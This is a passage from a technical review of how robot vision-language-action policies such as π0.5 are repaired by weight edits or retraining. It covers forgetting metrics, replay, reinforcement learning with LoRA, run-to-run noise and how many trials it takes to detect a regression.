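The guarantee doesn't cover instructions that contain the edited words, and those are ordinary words. Astra moved "grapes" all the way to "wine" because the paraphrases described a wine bottle as a container of fermented grapes. The edited robot therefore receives exactly the same input for "put the grapes in the bowl" as for "put the wine in the bowl". "Flat" moved halfway to "plate", "drinking" three quarters of the way to "mug", and "pull" three quarters of the way to "open". These changes apply whenever the words appear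 in a later instruction, whatever they mean there. Two of the four successes that the edit broke involved a round or rounded food container and an upper storage place. The edit had moved "round", "rounded" and "upper", although the researchers didn't trace which row was responsible.

One objection to editing the weights is that moving a row all the way to a single other word has the same effect as replacing the word in the instruction. A short substitution list in front of the frozen policy would do that, and the owner could read it and switch it off. When Zhang, Wang and Lin moved all 65 rows the full distance to Astra's targets, success reached 90.5%, and the difference from 92.0% could be due to chance. They did not compare the edit with a list written by a person, with automatic rewording or with LoRA. The valuable part of Astra's work may have been finding the right words, which could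 also be stored outside the weights.

### Copying the effect of a better instruction

Some misreadings don't come from a single word. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) gave the DROID version of π0.5 the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl" in the RoboLab simulator. The robot usually lifted the cube a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl.

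They reran the network from 21 recorded moments when the policy was about to drop the cube, keeping the images, joint positions and noise the same and changing only the text. Using other names for the cube made no difference, but moving "in the bowl" next to "cube" eliminated all but one to three of the drops. The policy had apparently connected the bowl only with the banana. The unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts when told to "put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", compared with 3 of 32 with the original instruction.

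The edit makes the network process the original instruction as if it were the explicit one. In each of 17 backbone layers, a weight matrix W turns 16,384 activations into 2,048 numbers that the layer adds to its result. Abbas and Seraj recorded the activations that enter W under the original instruction, at 72 positions in the input, and averaged them over six of the mistaken drops. These are the keys, the rows of a table K. For each key they also recorded how the layer's contribution differs under the explicit instruction. Those differences are the values, the rows of V. The weight change is

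ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

The formula computes a small weight change ΔW that makes each key produce approximately its value, so that KΔW ≈ V. The matrix KKᵀ holds the dot products between keys, and inverting it corrects for their overlap, so that two similar keys don't get the same correction twice. Adding λI puts a small number on the diagonal, which keeps the inversion stable and the change modest.

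The two-weight example used earlier to explain interference also shows a limit of the formula. With task A's input (1, 0.5) as the only key, a value of −0.5 and λ close to zero, the formula gives the same change as the gradient step and does the same damage to task B. An engineer can protect B by adding its input (0.5, 1) as a second key with a value of zero. The weight change is then about (−0.67, 0.33), which corrects A and leaves B at 1.5. But the third input, (−0.5, 1), which the original correction didn't affect, now produces about 1.17 instead of 0.5. A closed-form edit is guaranteed to preserve the outputs only for inputs at right angles to its keys and inputs the engineer lists for protection.

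On 128 starting positions not used to build it, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 failures and breaking two successes. A change of the same size in random directions had no effect. On the first 64 of these positions, the edited policy succeeded 50 times and the unedited policy with the longer, explicit instruction succeeded 57 times, a difference that could be due to chance. An owner who can give the explicit instruction therefore gains nothing from the edit on this task, but the edit helps when the instruction has to stay as it is.

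The edit is also large, changing 13.4% of the policy's stored values. A reduced version takes up only 0.16% of the policy's size when compressed, but still changes 7.4% of the values once applied. The number of weights changed indicates little about how local an edit is.

Abbas and Seraj ran the edited policy on the 15 other tasks in their survey. Picking up eyeglasses improved from 22 to 44 successes in 64, and putting a cube to the left of a bowl improved from 8 to 36. Putting the cube to the right stayed at zero. The gains are welcome, but they are still interference because the edit was meant for something else and nobody predicted them. Abbas and Seraj write that anyone deploying such an edit would need to check broadly for side effects.

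They found no significant change on the remaining 13 tasks, but the tests could have missed large changes. Each comparison had 16 or 32 pairs of attempts, and with the usual variation between runs, even 32 pairs reliably reveal only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. On five of the 13 tasks, the unedited policy succeeded at most three times in 32, so its success rate had little room to fall.

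### Where the edit goes

The same correction can have very different side effects depending on where in the network it is made. Abbas and Seraj rebuilt their correction from the same six mistakes, once in the action expert and once in the action head, the last layer, which turns the action expert's output into motor commands. They also tested a gated edit to the head by Claude Opus, which acts only when the activations resemble those at a mistaken drop.

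| Location of the edit | Cube then banana, of 64 | Eyeglasses, of 32 | Cube left of bowl, of 32 | Gripper closes in first action chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 14 | 4 | 2% |
| Backbone | 55 | 25 | 20 | 2% |
| Action expert | 20 | 11 | 2 | 52% |
| Action head, simple | 0 | not tested | not tested | 94% |
| Action head, gated | 30 | 12 | 1 | 9% |

The arm hasn't reached anything in the first action chunk, so if the gripper closes then, it is responding to the wrong situation. The simple head edit was meant to make the robot hold on to the cube, but it pushed the gripper toward closing almost equally when the robot was about to drop the cube and when it was approaching the banana with an open hand. The gated edit pushed about ten times harder when the robot was about to drop the cube than when it was approaching the banana.

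The backbone edit was also smaller, at a median 1.7% of each layer's weights. The edit to the action expert had to be about as large as the weights themselves, because the action expert scales down the output of the edited layers. The model misreads the instruction where it combines it with the images, and a small change there gave the unedited action expert the activations it would have had under the explicit instruction. This comparison covers only one task and one rewording, and a fault that arises in the action expert might need an edit there.

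### Faults that editing did not fix

To test whether a language model could produce such a repair without help, Abbas and Seraj gave seven copies of Claude Opus one failing task each. None of them could see the successful edit or the others' work. Each had up to 96 practice attempts and could build two edits, then submit one of them or the unchanged policy. Only the copy working on the cube and the banana passed. Its gated head edit raised the number of successes from 11 to 27 in 64 trials. Edits for the eyeglasses and for a mustard bottle produced gains that could be due to chance. The other four copies submitted the policy unchanged.

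The mustard bottle slips because the robot holds it by its narrow cap, and nothing in the recorded decisions predicted which grips would hold. After Claude strengthened the network's response to the word "left", the robot carried the bottle toward the correct bin in 30 of 32 attempts, but the grip still slipped. The policy could not handle a flat box at all. The box's long side is wider than the gripper's opening, so the robot has to turn its wrist first. In a separate experiment on this task, the best of ten edits got the wrist to a usable angle in all 16 attempts, up from nine, but the robot still never completed the task.

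Stacking three cubes is the clearest example of how an edit can fix a policy's decision but leave other problems in place. The policy often closed its empty gripper in the air above the first two cubes. With more time after the seven-task trial, Claude built an edit that cut these closures from 73 to 5. Successes rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, because the robot still couldn't place the third cube accurately.

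Perception errors were also hard to fix. When told to stack a yellow block on a red one, the arm often went for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. The backbone's activations clearly distinguish the two objects, but the action expert makes little use of the difference. Three edits that amplified this difference each scored 21 of 64, compared with 28 for the unedited policy, and suppressed the policy's useful habit of backing away after touching the wrong cube. Changing one weight so that the gripper closes more readily gave no net improvement across seven tasks, since it corrected 37 failed attempts but caused 37 others to fail.

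Astra did no better on faults unrelated to vocabulary. Zhang, Wang and Lin ran 13 more sessions on such faults, and 12 ended with no edit kept. In three sessions, Astra tried to make π0.5 recover from its mistakes. The gripper opened and closed many times in failed attempts, which looked like a cause of failure, but in one session Astra found that this happened only because failed attempts last longer. One edit made the gripper reopen more often after grasping nothing, but successes went from 213 to 208 of 352. In another three sessions, Astra worked on objects in new positions and new tasks in familiar scenes, and it withdrew its edits in all three. One of these edits was later found to raise overall successes slightly, from 868 to 890 of 1,484, although not for objects in new positions.

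The remaining seven sessions were on Fast-WAM, the video-based policy also used in RoboThink. They produced the only edit that Astra kept, which raised success from 48.0% to 48.7%, a difference well within chance. Astra usually discarded edits that failed its own checks, which counts in the method's favour, but an owner would still have had no demonstrable improvement after 13 attempts.

### When to edit and when to train

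Abbas and Seraj conclude that engineers should edit the weights when the network does the right thing under some input, and train it when no such input exists. This rule fits their own results and the paraphrase repairs, where the standard instruction already worked. An input that works shows that the network already has the skill, and it gives the engineer activations to copy.

Finding a better input doesn't guarantee that an edit will work, as Fast-WAM shows. Some benchmark instructions end in codes for the scene, such as "view 0 0 100 2 354 initstate 0". Removing the codes raised Fast-WAM's successes from 102 to 147 of 210 attempts. Four of Astra's sessions tried to edit the policy to ignore the codes. One edit raised successes from 334 to 359 of 700, but Astra withdrew it after it failed a check on reworded instructions. Two sessions returned the original weights, and the fourth produced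 an edit with no significant gain. The researchers' constructions differ from Abbas and Seraj's formula, which might do better.

A known-good input isn't always necessary either. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) addresses physical faults in π0.5, such as a gripper that stops and hovers a few centimetres above a bell. Claude Opus 5.5 searched the action expert's 73,728 neurons for ones that were almost never active. A neuron in these layers responds to a pattern in its input by adding a fixed contribution to the output. Claude rewrote two of the nearly inactive neurons per task, one for each arm, so that they respond to the stuck position by adding a small corrective movement, such as lowering the gripper. This is much like an external correction with a switch, except that the correction and the switch are both inside the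 weights.

Three of the five repairs worked on new scenes:

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

When Claude reversed the bell edit so that it raised the gripper, hovering became more common and success fell from 91 to 64 of the first 100 scenes. This is good evidence that the edit works as intended. A repair meant to stop a can from twisting out of the grip lowered the arm as planned, but not far enough to help significantly. The repair for a switch failed in practice.

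These robots could already do most of each task, and someone could describe the missing movement in a few words. Nobody could do that for the flat box or the third cube. The rule therefore seems too narrow, since editing can also work when the failure is easy to recognise and a simple movement corrects it. The repairs still did some damage within their own tasks. With the hammer and the basket, about 11% of the scenes that the original policy had solved now failed, some of them presumably by chance. Coelho and Solowjow give no success rates for other tasks. The neurons were inactive on the tasks that Claude checked, but they might be active on others.

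The other half of the rule, to train when no input works, is still untested, because neither Abbas and Seraj nor Zhang, Wang and Lin fine-tuned the policy on the faults that editing couldn't fix. The basket result suggests that editing and fine-tuning can complement each other, since that policy had already been fine-tuned for 30,000 steps on the same task.

All three of these studies were done in simulation. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that a network with weights written by language models steered a real tractor, but that network is a guidance controller and has no other tasks that an edit could damage. A simulator makes editing much easier. In Coelho and Solowjow's work, the simulator gave Claude exact measurements of each failure. The hammer repair took four drafts, and some of the first three caused new misses. In a real kitchen, those drafts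 would have to run on the robot. An owner who uses a hosted policy usually couldn't edit it at all.

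## How much other tasks change when one task is retrained

When no edit will fix a fault, someone has to train the policy on new data, which may change its performance on other tasks. How much it changes is the main factual dispute about generalist policies. Published results range from almost no loss to nearly total loss, mainly because researchers trained the policies in different ways, but also because they measured the loss differently.

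### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure is negative backward transfer (NBT), the average drop in success on earlier tasks after the policy learns later ones. Liu and colleagues define it in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* for a policy that learns K tasks in order. Let c(k, τ) be the success rate on task k after training on task τ. Then

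NBTₖ = 1/(K − k) · Σ [c(k, k) − c(k, τ)], summed over τ from k + 1 to K

NBT = 1/K · Σ NBTₖ, summed over k from 1 to K

The last task has no later tasks and counts as zero. Suppose a robot learns to handle cups, then towels, then drawers:

| Task tested | After cups | After towels | After drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Towels | – | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Drawers | – | – | 0.85 |

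Success with cups drops by 0.10 after the towel training and by 0.30 after the drawer training, for an average of 0.20. Success with towels drops by 0.10. NBT is therefore (0.20 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.10.

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different calculation. It counts only the drop at the end of the sequence and leaves the last task out of the average. For this robot, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points of forgetting, twice what the other calculation gives for the same results.

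Both versions can understate forgetting. A gain on one task can cancel a loss on another, and a policy that never learns a task well has little to forget. Losing a skill completely adds 0.90 to the sum if its success rate started at 0.90, but only 0.40 if it started at 0.40. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing each drop by the initial success rate to correct for this. NBT also doesn't measure the loss of abilities the base policy had before the sequence began, so researchers have to test those separately.

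### Ordinary fine-tuning and a simple remedy

Yadav and colleagues tested how training a policy on one new task affects the tasks it already knows. They started from a version of π0, the first model in Physical Intelligence's series, that had learned 117 LIBERO tasks. They trained the whole network on one new task, such as putting two mugs on two plates, using about 45 demonstrations, and tested it on 20 of the old tasks at several points during training. The longer they trained, the less often the policy succeeded at the old tasks. With enough training, it could also get worse at the new task, even in the scene where the demonstrations took place.

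A lower learning rate slowed the loss of old skills but didn't stop it, and the policy performed worse on altered versions of the new task. A higher learning rate reduced success on every task to nearly zero.

Their remedy, RETAIN, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the update to keep. In the earlier two-weight example of interference, the old weights are (1, 1) and the new ones are (0.6, 0.8), so α = 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.9). Task A's output is then 1.25, halfway to its target of 1.0, and task B's is 1.3 instead of the correct 1.5. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, this removes three quarters of A's loss and adds only a quarter as much loss to B as the full update did.

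Real networks aren't linear, and Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why merging works as well as it does. They found that the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning. Merging moves the weights in a straight line from their old values, so it produces a different policy than stopping the training early would.

The merged policies were also tested on a real DROID arm, using the whiteboard and dish-rack tasks. In the setting recorded in the training data, the usual fine-tuning methods scored 70% to 80%, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. In unfamiliar settings, those methods averaged 30% to 50%, while the merged policies scored over 60% on the dish-rack task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task. Each score comes from ten trials per setting.

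Yadav and colleagues also tested the policies on other real-world tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. They describe these as 44 tasks, but their tables list 17 instructions with two or four trials each, for 44 trials in all. The merged policies did about as well as the base policy. With so few trials, though, chance could easily hide a loss of ten percentage points, and a complete loss of one skill would barely change the average.

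Merging needs no old data, though it worked better when the fine-tuning included some of the original training data. It adds nothing to the network that runs on the robot, but it requires access to both sets of weights, and someone has to choose α by testing the robot in an extra setting. When the robot learned the dish task and then the whiteboard task, merging preserved the dish skill better than mixing in the old data without merging.

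### How much old data replay needs

Liu and colleagues taught policies the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another, replaying some recordings from earlier tasks each time. They compared π0 and GR00T N1.5, which have about three billion weights each, with small policies trained from scratch. Half of each training batch came from the old tasks and half from the new one. The table gives average NBT over four suites for the two VLAs and a small transformer, a network with about 15 million weights:

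| Stored data per old task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moments, about 20% | −0.016 | 0.027 | 0.245 |
| 100 moments, about 2% | 0.145 | 0.269 | 0.443 |
| 10 moments, about 0.2% | 0.570 | 0.752 | 0.617 |

With a fifth of the old data available during retraining, the pretrained models forgot almost nothing, and π0 improved slightly on its earlier tasks. The paper's summary mentions zero forgetting with 2% of the data, but that describes the best cases. With 2%, π0 lost over 14 percentage points on average and GR00T nearly 27.

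Without replay, NBT on LIBERO-Object was 0.70 for π0 and 0.75 for GR00T. The tasks are very similar, since each involves putting one grocery item in a basket. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, made little difference (0.61 and 0.77).

An owner who trains on demonstrations also can't rely on two common precautions, LoRA and a frozen backbone, to protect the other tasks. In these experiments, Liu and colleagues trained π0's language model and action expert with LoRA and froze GR00T's entire backbone. Without replay, both models still lost most of what they had learned.

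Pretraining let the policy learn the new tasks well and keep the old ones. NBT alone doesn't show this benefit, because a copy of π0 trained from scratch also had an NBT close to zero with 20% replay. But that copy had learned less, with an average success rate of 66% over three suites, against 86% for the fully pretrained model.

The lost skills also came back quickly. In one experiment with very little replay, Liu and colleagues retrained π0's backbone on a task after it had learned the next one. It regained its best earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. The small transformer needed more steps than it had originally on three of the four suites. Much of π0's knowledge of the task must therefore have survived, even though the robot could no longer use it. But the retraining used all the old demonstrations, so this is little help to an owner who doesn't have them.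 The owner would also have to know which skill had been lost.

### Replay on real robots and in altered scenes

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, repeated this kind of experiment with π0.5 and two real robot arms. They trained on one sequence of five single-arm tasks and another of five two-arm tasks, including folding clothes. Tasks were scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit. After ordinary fine-tuning on each sequence, scores on the earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 81.0 points for the single-arm tasks and 68.6 for the two-arm tasks. With replay, they rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

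A small store of old data was enough here to prevent losses on earlier tasks. Keeping 2% of the recordings changed scores on those tasks by +0.25 points, while keeping only 0.2% changed them by −8.95. How often training used the old data also mattered. When only 5% of training batches came from the store, the scores fell by 21.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations underestimate forgetting because the tasks are too similar and the models may have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Researchers also often set the scale of the robot's actions using data from all the tasks, which isn't possible when future tasks are unknown. These criticisms are sound, but the results with and without replay resemble those in simulation. Losses of 69 to 81 points are close to the simulated NBT of 0.70 to 0.75, although the two measures differ somewhat.

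More seriously, replay may protect a task only in the recorded scenes. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, reproduced the result for π0 with 1,000 stored moments per task. They then tested the old tasks with changes to the camera angle, lighting, background, layout, robot's starting position, instruction wording or amount of sensor noise.

| Suite | NBT in the original scenes | NBT in altered scenes |
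|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Right after learning a task, the policy already performed worse in the altered scenes. Its remaining success there often disappeared after it learned one or two more tasks. The figure for LIBERO-10 may be smaller only because the policy had less success to lose on these harder tasks.

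Ruiz and colleagues also examined the network's activations and found that in altered scenes they still encoded the object's position, but in a different form, so a simple decoder trained on the original scenes could not extract it. This fits the quick recovery that Liu and colleagues observed, since in both cases the network kept information it no longer used properly.

The altered scenes are the more realistic test for a robot in a laundromat or a kitchen. An owner who keeps 20% of the towel recordings for replay and retests the robot with the same table and lighting might find no loss, but the robot could still fail when someone moves the table. Ruiz and colleagues tested only this form of replay, and only on π0 in simulation, so more varied recordings might protect the policy better.

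### Reinforcement learning with little forgetting

Hu and colleagues report almost no forgetting without replay. They used on-policy reinforcement learning with LoRA, mainly on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks. For each of three LIBERO suites, they trained the policy on five tasks in sequence and held out five others for testing. After the last task, negative backward transfer (NBT), the average drop in success on earlier tasks, was 0.3 percentage points on Spatial, 1.0 on Object and −2.4 on LIBERO-10. Success on the held-out tasks rose by 3 to 6 points.

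The policy makes eight attempts from the same start, and training weights each attempt by its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

A = (R − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R)

R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The negative advantage makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

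The result held when Hu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, gave each task its own camera position or lighting, or used other models and simulators. Policies that generate their actions from noise, as π0 does, needed tighter limits on the update, such as a smaller LoRA rank. All the experiments were in simulation.

To find out what prevented the forgetting, they removed one ingredient at a time on the Spatial suite:

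| Version | Trained tasks, before and after | NBT, in points | Unpractised tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 56.9% → 29.9% | 78.7 | 51.5% → 1.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without LoRA | 56.9% → 7.3% | 40.9 | 51.5% → 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on a small network | 66.8% → 13.1% | 11.4 | 56.2% → 0.0% |

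Removing any one of the three ruined the policy. In the last row, the small network lost nearly everything but had an NBT of only 11.4. NBT is misleading here because it counts only losses that come after a task's own training, and most of the damage to tasks came before their turn in the sequence.

### Three explanations

Hu and colleagues explain the role of reinforcement learning by comparing the directions in which the two methods move the weights:

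Supervised: average of ∇ log πθ(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrator's actions

Reinforcement: average of A · ∇ log πθ(a | o, ℓ) over the policy's own actions

Supervised training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the policy would almost never have done it. Reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only actions that the policy already tries, tends to stay close to the base policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

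KL = average of log [πθ(a | o, ℓ)/π_base(a | o, ℓ)] over the new policy's actions

Suppose a robot grips cups by the handle 95% of the time and by the rim 5% of the time. Training it to use the rim 90% of the time gives a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the original policy. If the rim grip had started at one in a million, the same change would give 12.1. Hu and colleagues cite research in which forgetting in language models increased with this divergence. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting, since the version without LoRA also collapsed.

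The second explanation is that, as Mirzadeh and colleagues argued, a very large network has room for updates that barely affect old skills. Hu and colleagues measured this with what they call Fisher energy:

E = Σ f_d g_d² / Σ g_d²

Here g_d is the new task's gradient for weight d, and f_d is the average squared gradient for that weight on the pretraining tasks, scaled so that the largest f_d is 1. A high f_d means the pretraining tasks are sensitive to that weight. If two weights have f_d values of 1 and 0.01, a gradient of (0.1, 1), which mainly changes the second weight, has an energy of 0.02. A gradient of (1, 0.1) has an energy of 0.99.

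The energy was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network, which supports the explanation. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the scaling depends on the single most sensitive weight, and a network with billions of weights is more likely to contain an extreme one. That would lower its energy even if the typical weight were no safer to change. The calculation also ignores the combined effects of weights.

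The third explanation is that LoRA prevents very large changes in a few layers. Hu and colleagues measured the effective rank of each layer's update, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the layer changed. With a LoRA rank of 512, the average effective rank was 303, close to the 325 for full training, yet NBT was only 0.6 points, compared with 40.9 for full training. Effective rank varied much more across layers in full training, with a standard deviation of 465, compared with 89 for LoRA.

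This suggests that a few heavily changed layers did the damage, but another cause is possible. By another measure, the nuclear norm, the total change was about ten times larger with full training. Both versions also used the same learning rate. The policy succeeded only 7.3% of the time on the tasks it had just practised, which looks like the result of unstable training, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the damage.

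### The cost of separating or merging

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with more protective ones. The table shows final success on the trained tasks and, in the last column, the average change on unpractised tasks across the three suites.

| Method | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 | Unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 56.9% | 55.6% | 83.0% | – |
| One shared adapter, tasks in sequence | 81.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% | +4.9 points |
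| Separate adapter for each task | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 0 |
| Merging after each task, α = 0.5 | 66.0% | 76.6% | 86.2% | +2.9 points |
| All tasks trained together | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% | +3.2 points |

Separate adapters reduce performance on the trained tasks by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, but they also eliminate the improvement on unpractised tasks. An owner who cares about a fixed list of jobs might gladly accept that.

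Merging lost much more of the gain from training, keeping only about 40% to 55%, and its NBT was between 0.8 and 2.9 points, slightly worse than with no protection. This is consistent with the results for RETAIN. Averaging with the old weights helps when training does a lot of damage to other tasks, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but when training does almost none, averaging mostly discards what the policy has learned.

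### Which result applies to an owner

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Pretrained policies resist forgetting when the training includes enough old data or follows Hu and colleagues' recipe. Policies that are only fine-tuned on demonstrations, one task after another, forget most of what they learned, both in simulation and on real robot arms.

An owner who corrects a robot with demonstrations is using supervised training, and without the maker's private training data, the owner can't use replay to protect the abilities the robot came with. The closest experiment is a supervised run by Hu and colleagues, who trained a policy on 432 demonstrations of tasks it could already do about half the time. Its success rate on similar tasks it hadn't practised fell from 51.5% to 1.1%.

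That run covered five tasks in sequence and used settings from a method designed for something else, so it may exaggerate the damage from one small correction. The losses Yadav and colleagues observed grew gradually with more training, which suggests that a brief correction would do less harm. None of these studies measured how a single short correction on a real robot affects other tasks, although such corrections are probably the most common kind of update.

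Reinforcement learning doesn't need old data, but it requires many attempts. Hu and colleagues used 10,240 attempts per task on the Spatial and Object suites, which would take about a week of continuous running at one per minute. They also chose tasks that the policy already completed some of the time, because a policy that never succeeds gets no useful reward. Other reward-based training has caused losses, as Korniak and colleagues found with wine bottles. Protection against such losses seems to depend on the whole training recipe, so a user who changes part of it would have to test it again.

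### The backbone's general image understanding

Some forgetting happens before the owner receives the robot. Training a VLA's backbone to produce movements can destroy its original ability to answer questions about pictures. This loss is different from the damage one robot task does to another, and NBT on robot tasks doesn't measure it.

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, on robot data. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about images did not prevent the decline. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that couldn't recognise the objects but still answered would be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have been able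 to recognise the objects.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after training on robot recordings. On a test of reading text in images, the model that OpenVLA was built from scored 42.5, and OpenVLA scored zero. On a broad test of university-level questions, the score fell from 35.0 to 26.3. π0.5 also did poorly on most of these tests, although its training had included other kinds of data.

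One method writes each movement as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and trains only a LoRA update. The resulting policy kept over 85% of the original model's performance. A version that used arbitrary symbols for the numbers kept about as much, so LoRA was probably the main reason. But keeping the backbone's knowledge did not guarantee that the robot could act on it. When told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, a real arm succeeded 60% of the time with the policy that used text and only 30% with the one that used symbols.

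Writing movements as text is slow, at a median of 6.1 seconds per round of actions, and this version couldn't rotate the gripper. OpenVLA was also better at picking up a carrot, even though it had lost its ability to answer questions. That loss may hardly matter for a robot with a few fixed jobs, but it matters more for requests that rely on general knowledge, like the one involving Taylor Swift's photograph.

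Protecting the right part of the backbone can also improve the robot's success rate. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of a small VLA while training it on robot data. With nothing frozen, it succeeded in 13.5% of trials on familiar simulated tasks and 8.9% on unfamiliar ones. Freezing one of its two image encoders, which carries information about shape and depth, raised these figures to 30.5% and 33.6%. Freezing the language layers reduced success almost to zero, because those layers had to adapt to produce actions. Freezing helped less consistently on the LIBERO benchmark, so the researchers recommend keeping the image encoders close to their original weights and letting the language layers change more.

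### Changes that success rates miss

All the forgetting figures for robot tasks above come from success rates or scores for completed steps. If an update for cups makes the robot fold towels twice as fast, swing its arm closer to the person beside it, or squeeze harder, NBT is still zero as long as the towel ends up folded. An owner could reasonably call all of these changes unwanted, and they meet the definition of interference.

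No published study appears to have measured speed, path or grip on old tasks before and after retraining. The nearest evidence comes from *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), which left the weights of several VLAs unchanged, altered their inputs and compared only the successful runs. These runs still differed from normal ones in duration, jerkiness and how much the gripper moved. Moving the camera made all three more variable for every model and every set of tasks. If a new camera angle can change how a robot succeeds, new weights presumably can too.

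Different training methods can also produce equally successful policies that move differently. *Trajectory-Consistent Flow Matching for Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares three methods that all succeeded almost every time on simple simulated tasks. When the task was opening a drawer, one method scored 446.3 and another scored 386.6 on a measure that penalises jerky and inefficient movement.

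A study of how retraining changes a robot's movement would have to compare only successful runs. Otherwise, an update that made the robot freeze more often could look like an improvement in how it moves. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), π0.5 appeared to move very smoothly on two-armed tasks only because it often stalled; 95.3% of its failed attempts involved little motion. Similarly, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a stability score of 0.90 for π0.5 on a rotation task that it completed only 10% of the time.

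## Whether an unwanted change would be noticed

A policy that has become worse at folding towels still runs without an error message, because its motor commands are still valid. Nothing in the software specifies how a folded towel should look, so somebody has to watch the robot fold one to notice the change.

Programmers catch unwanted changes with regression tests, which check after every change to the code that a set of inputs still produces the known correct outputs. A robot policy has no such list of correct outputs. Retraining also changes almost every motor command slightly, and most of these changes are harmless, so comparing the old and new commands wouldn't show which tasks the robot now does worse. The engineer has to run the robot, wait for it to finish and put the objects back. Some tests are too risky to complete. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests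 of fine-tuned policies on real robots in which safety concerns ended one set of 25 trials after the first trial and another after the ninth.

Nobody can list all the tasks, because the user can type any instruction. Ten verbs, 50 objects and 20 places already make 10,000 instructions, and the furniture layout and lighting can vary for each one.

### Different results from the same weights

Even a test of the right task can mislead, because results can vary between runs of the same policy. Abbas and Seraj ran the same weights twice from the same simulated starting positions, and about a third of the outcomes flipped between success and failure. Two runs of one policy whose weights they had edited differed on 18 of 64 starts, and reruns of an unedited policy on a stacking task differed on 45% to 58%.

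In one task, the robot had to put a box of butter on a box of raisins. The unedited policy succeeded from 14 of 16 starts on the first run and from 8 of the same 16 on the second, with the same weights. All six changes were from success to failure, which gives a p-value of 0.031 on the standard test for paired results. An engineer who had retrained the policy between the two runs would have reported a statistically significant loss.

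The cause of the variation is uncertain, but Abbas and Seraj suspect that the simulator's GPU calculations don't repeat exactly. The first camera images sometimes differed between runs even with the same random seed and robot position. The policy then carries out a whole chunk of actions before it processes another image, so a tiny difference can lead to a missed grasp.

This noise limits what a paired comparison can find. The smallest change it can reliably detect is about

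d = (1.96 + 0.84) √(q/n)

where n is the number of pairs and q is the share of pairs in which the two runs disagree. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real change of size d four times out of five. Abbas and Seraj give the results for q = 0.3:

| Pairs of runs | Smallest detectable change in success |
|---|---|
| 32 | 27 points |
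| 64 | 19 points |
| 128 | 14 points |
| 256 | 10 points |

The noise is sometimes lower. When Huang, Lin and colleagues ran their base policy twice on 18 LIBERO tasks, about 4% of the outcomes differed. Because the noise varies, an engineer has to compare two runs of the old policy before comparing the old policy with the new one, as Abbas and Seraj recommend.

### How many trials a check takes

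On a real robot, nobody can restore a starting position exactly, so engineers often have to compare two separate sets of trials. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, each version needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. To tell 90% success from 80%, the numerator is (0.99 + 0.42)², or 1.99, and the denominator is 0.01. That makes 199 trials per version, or 398 for a single task. Roboticists usually run between 10 and 60, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*

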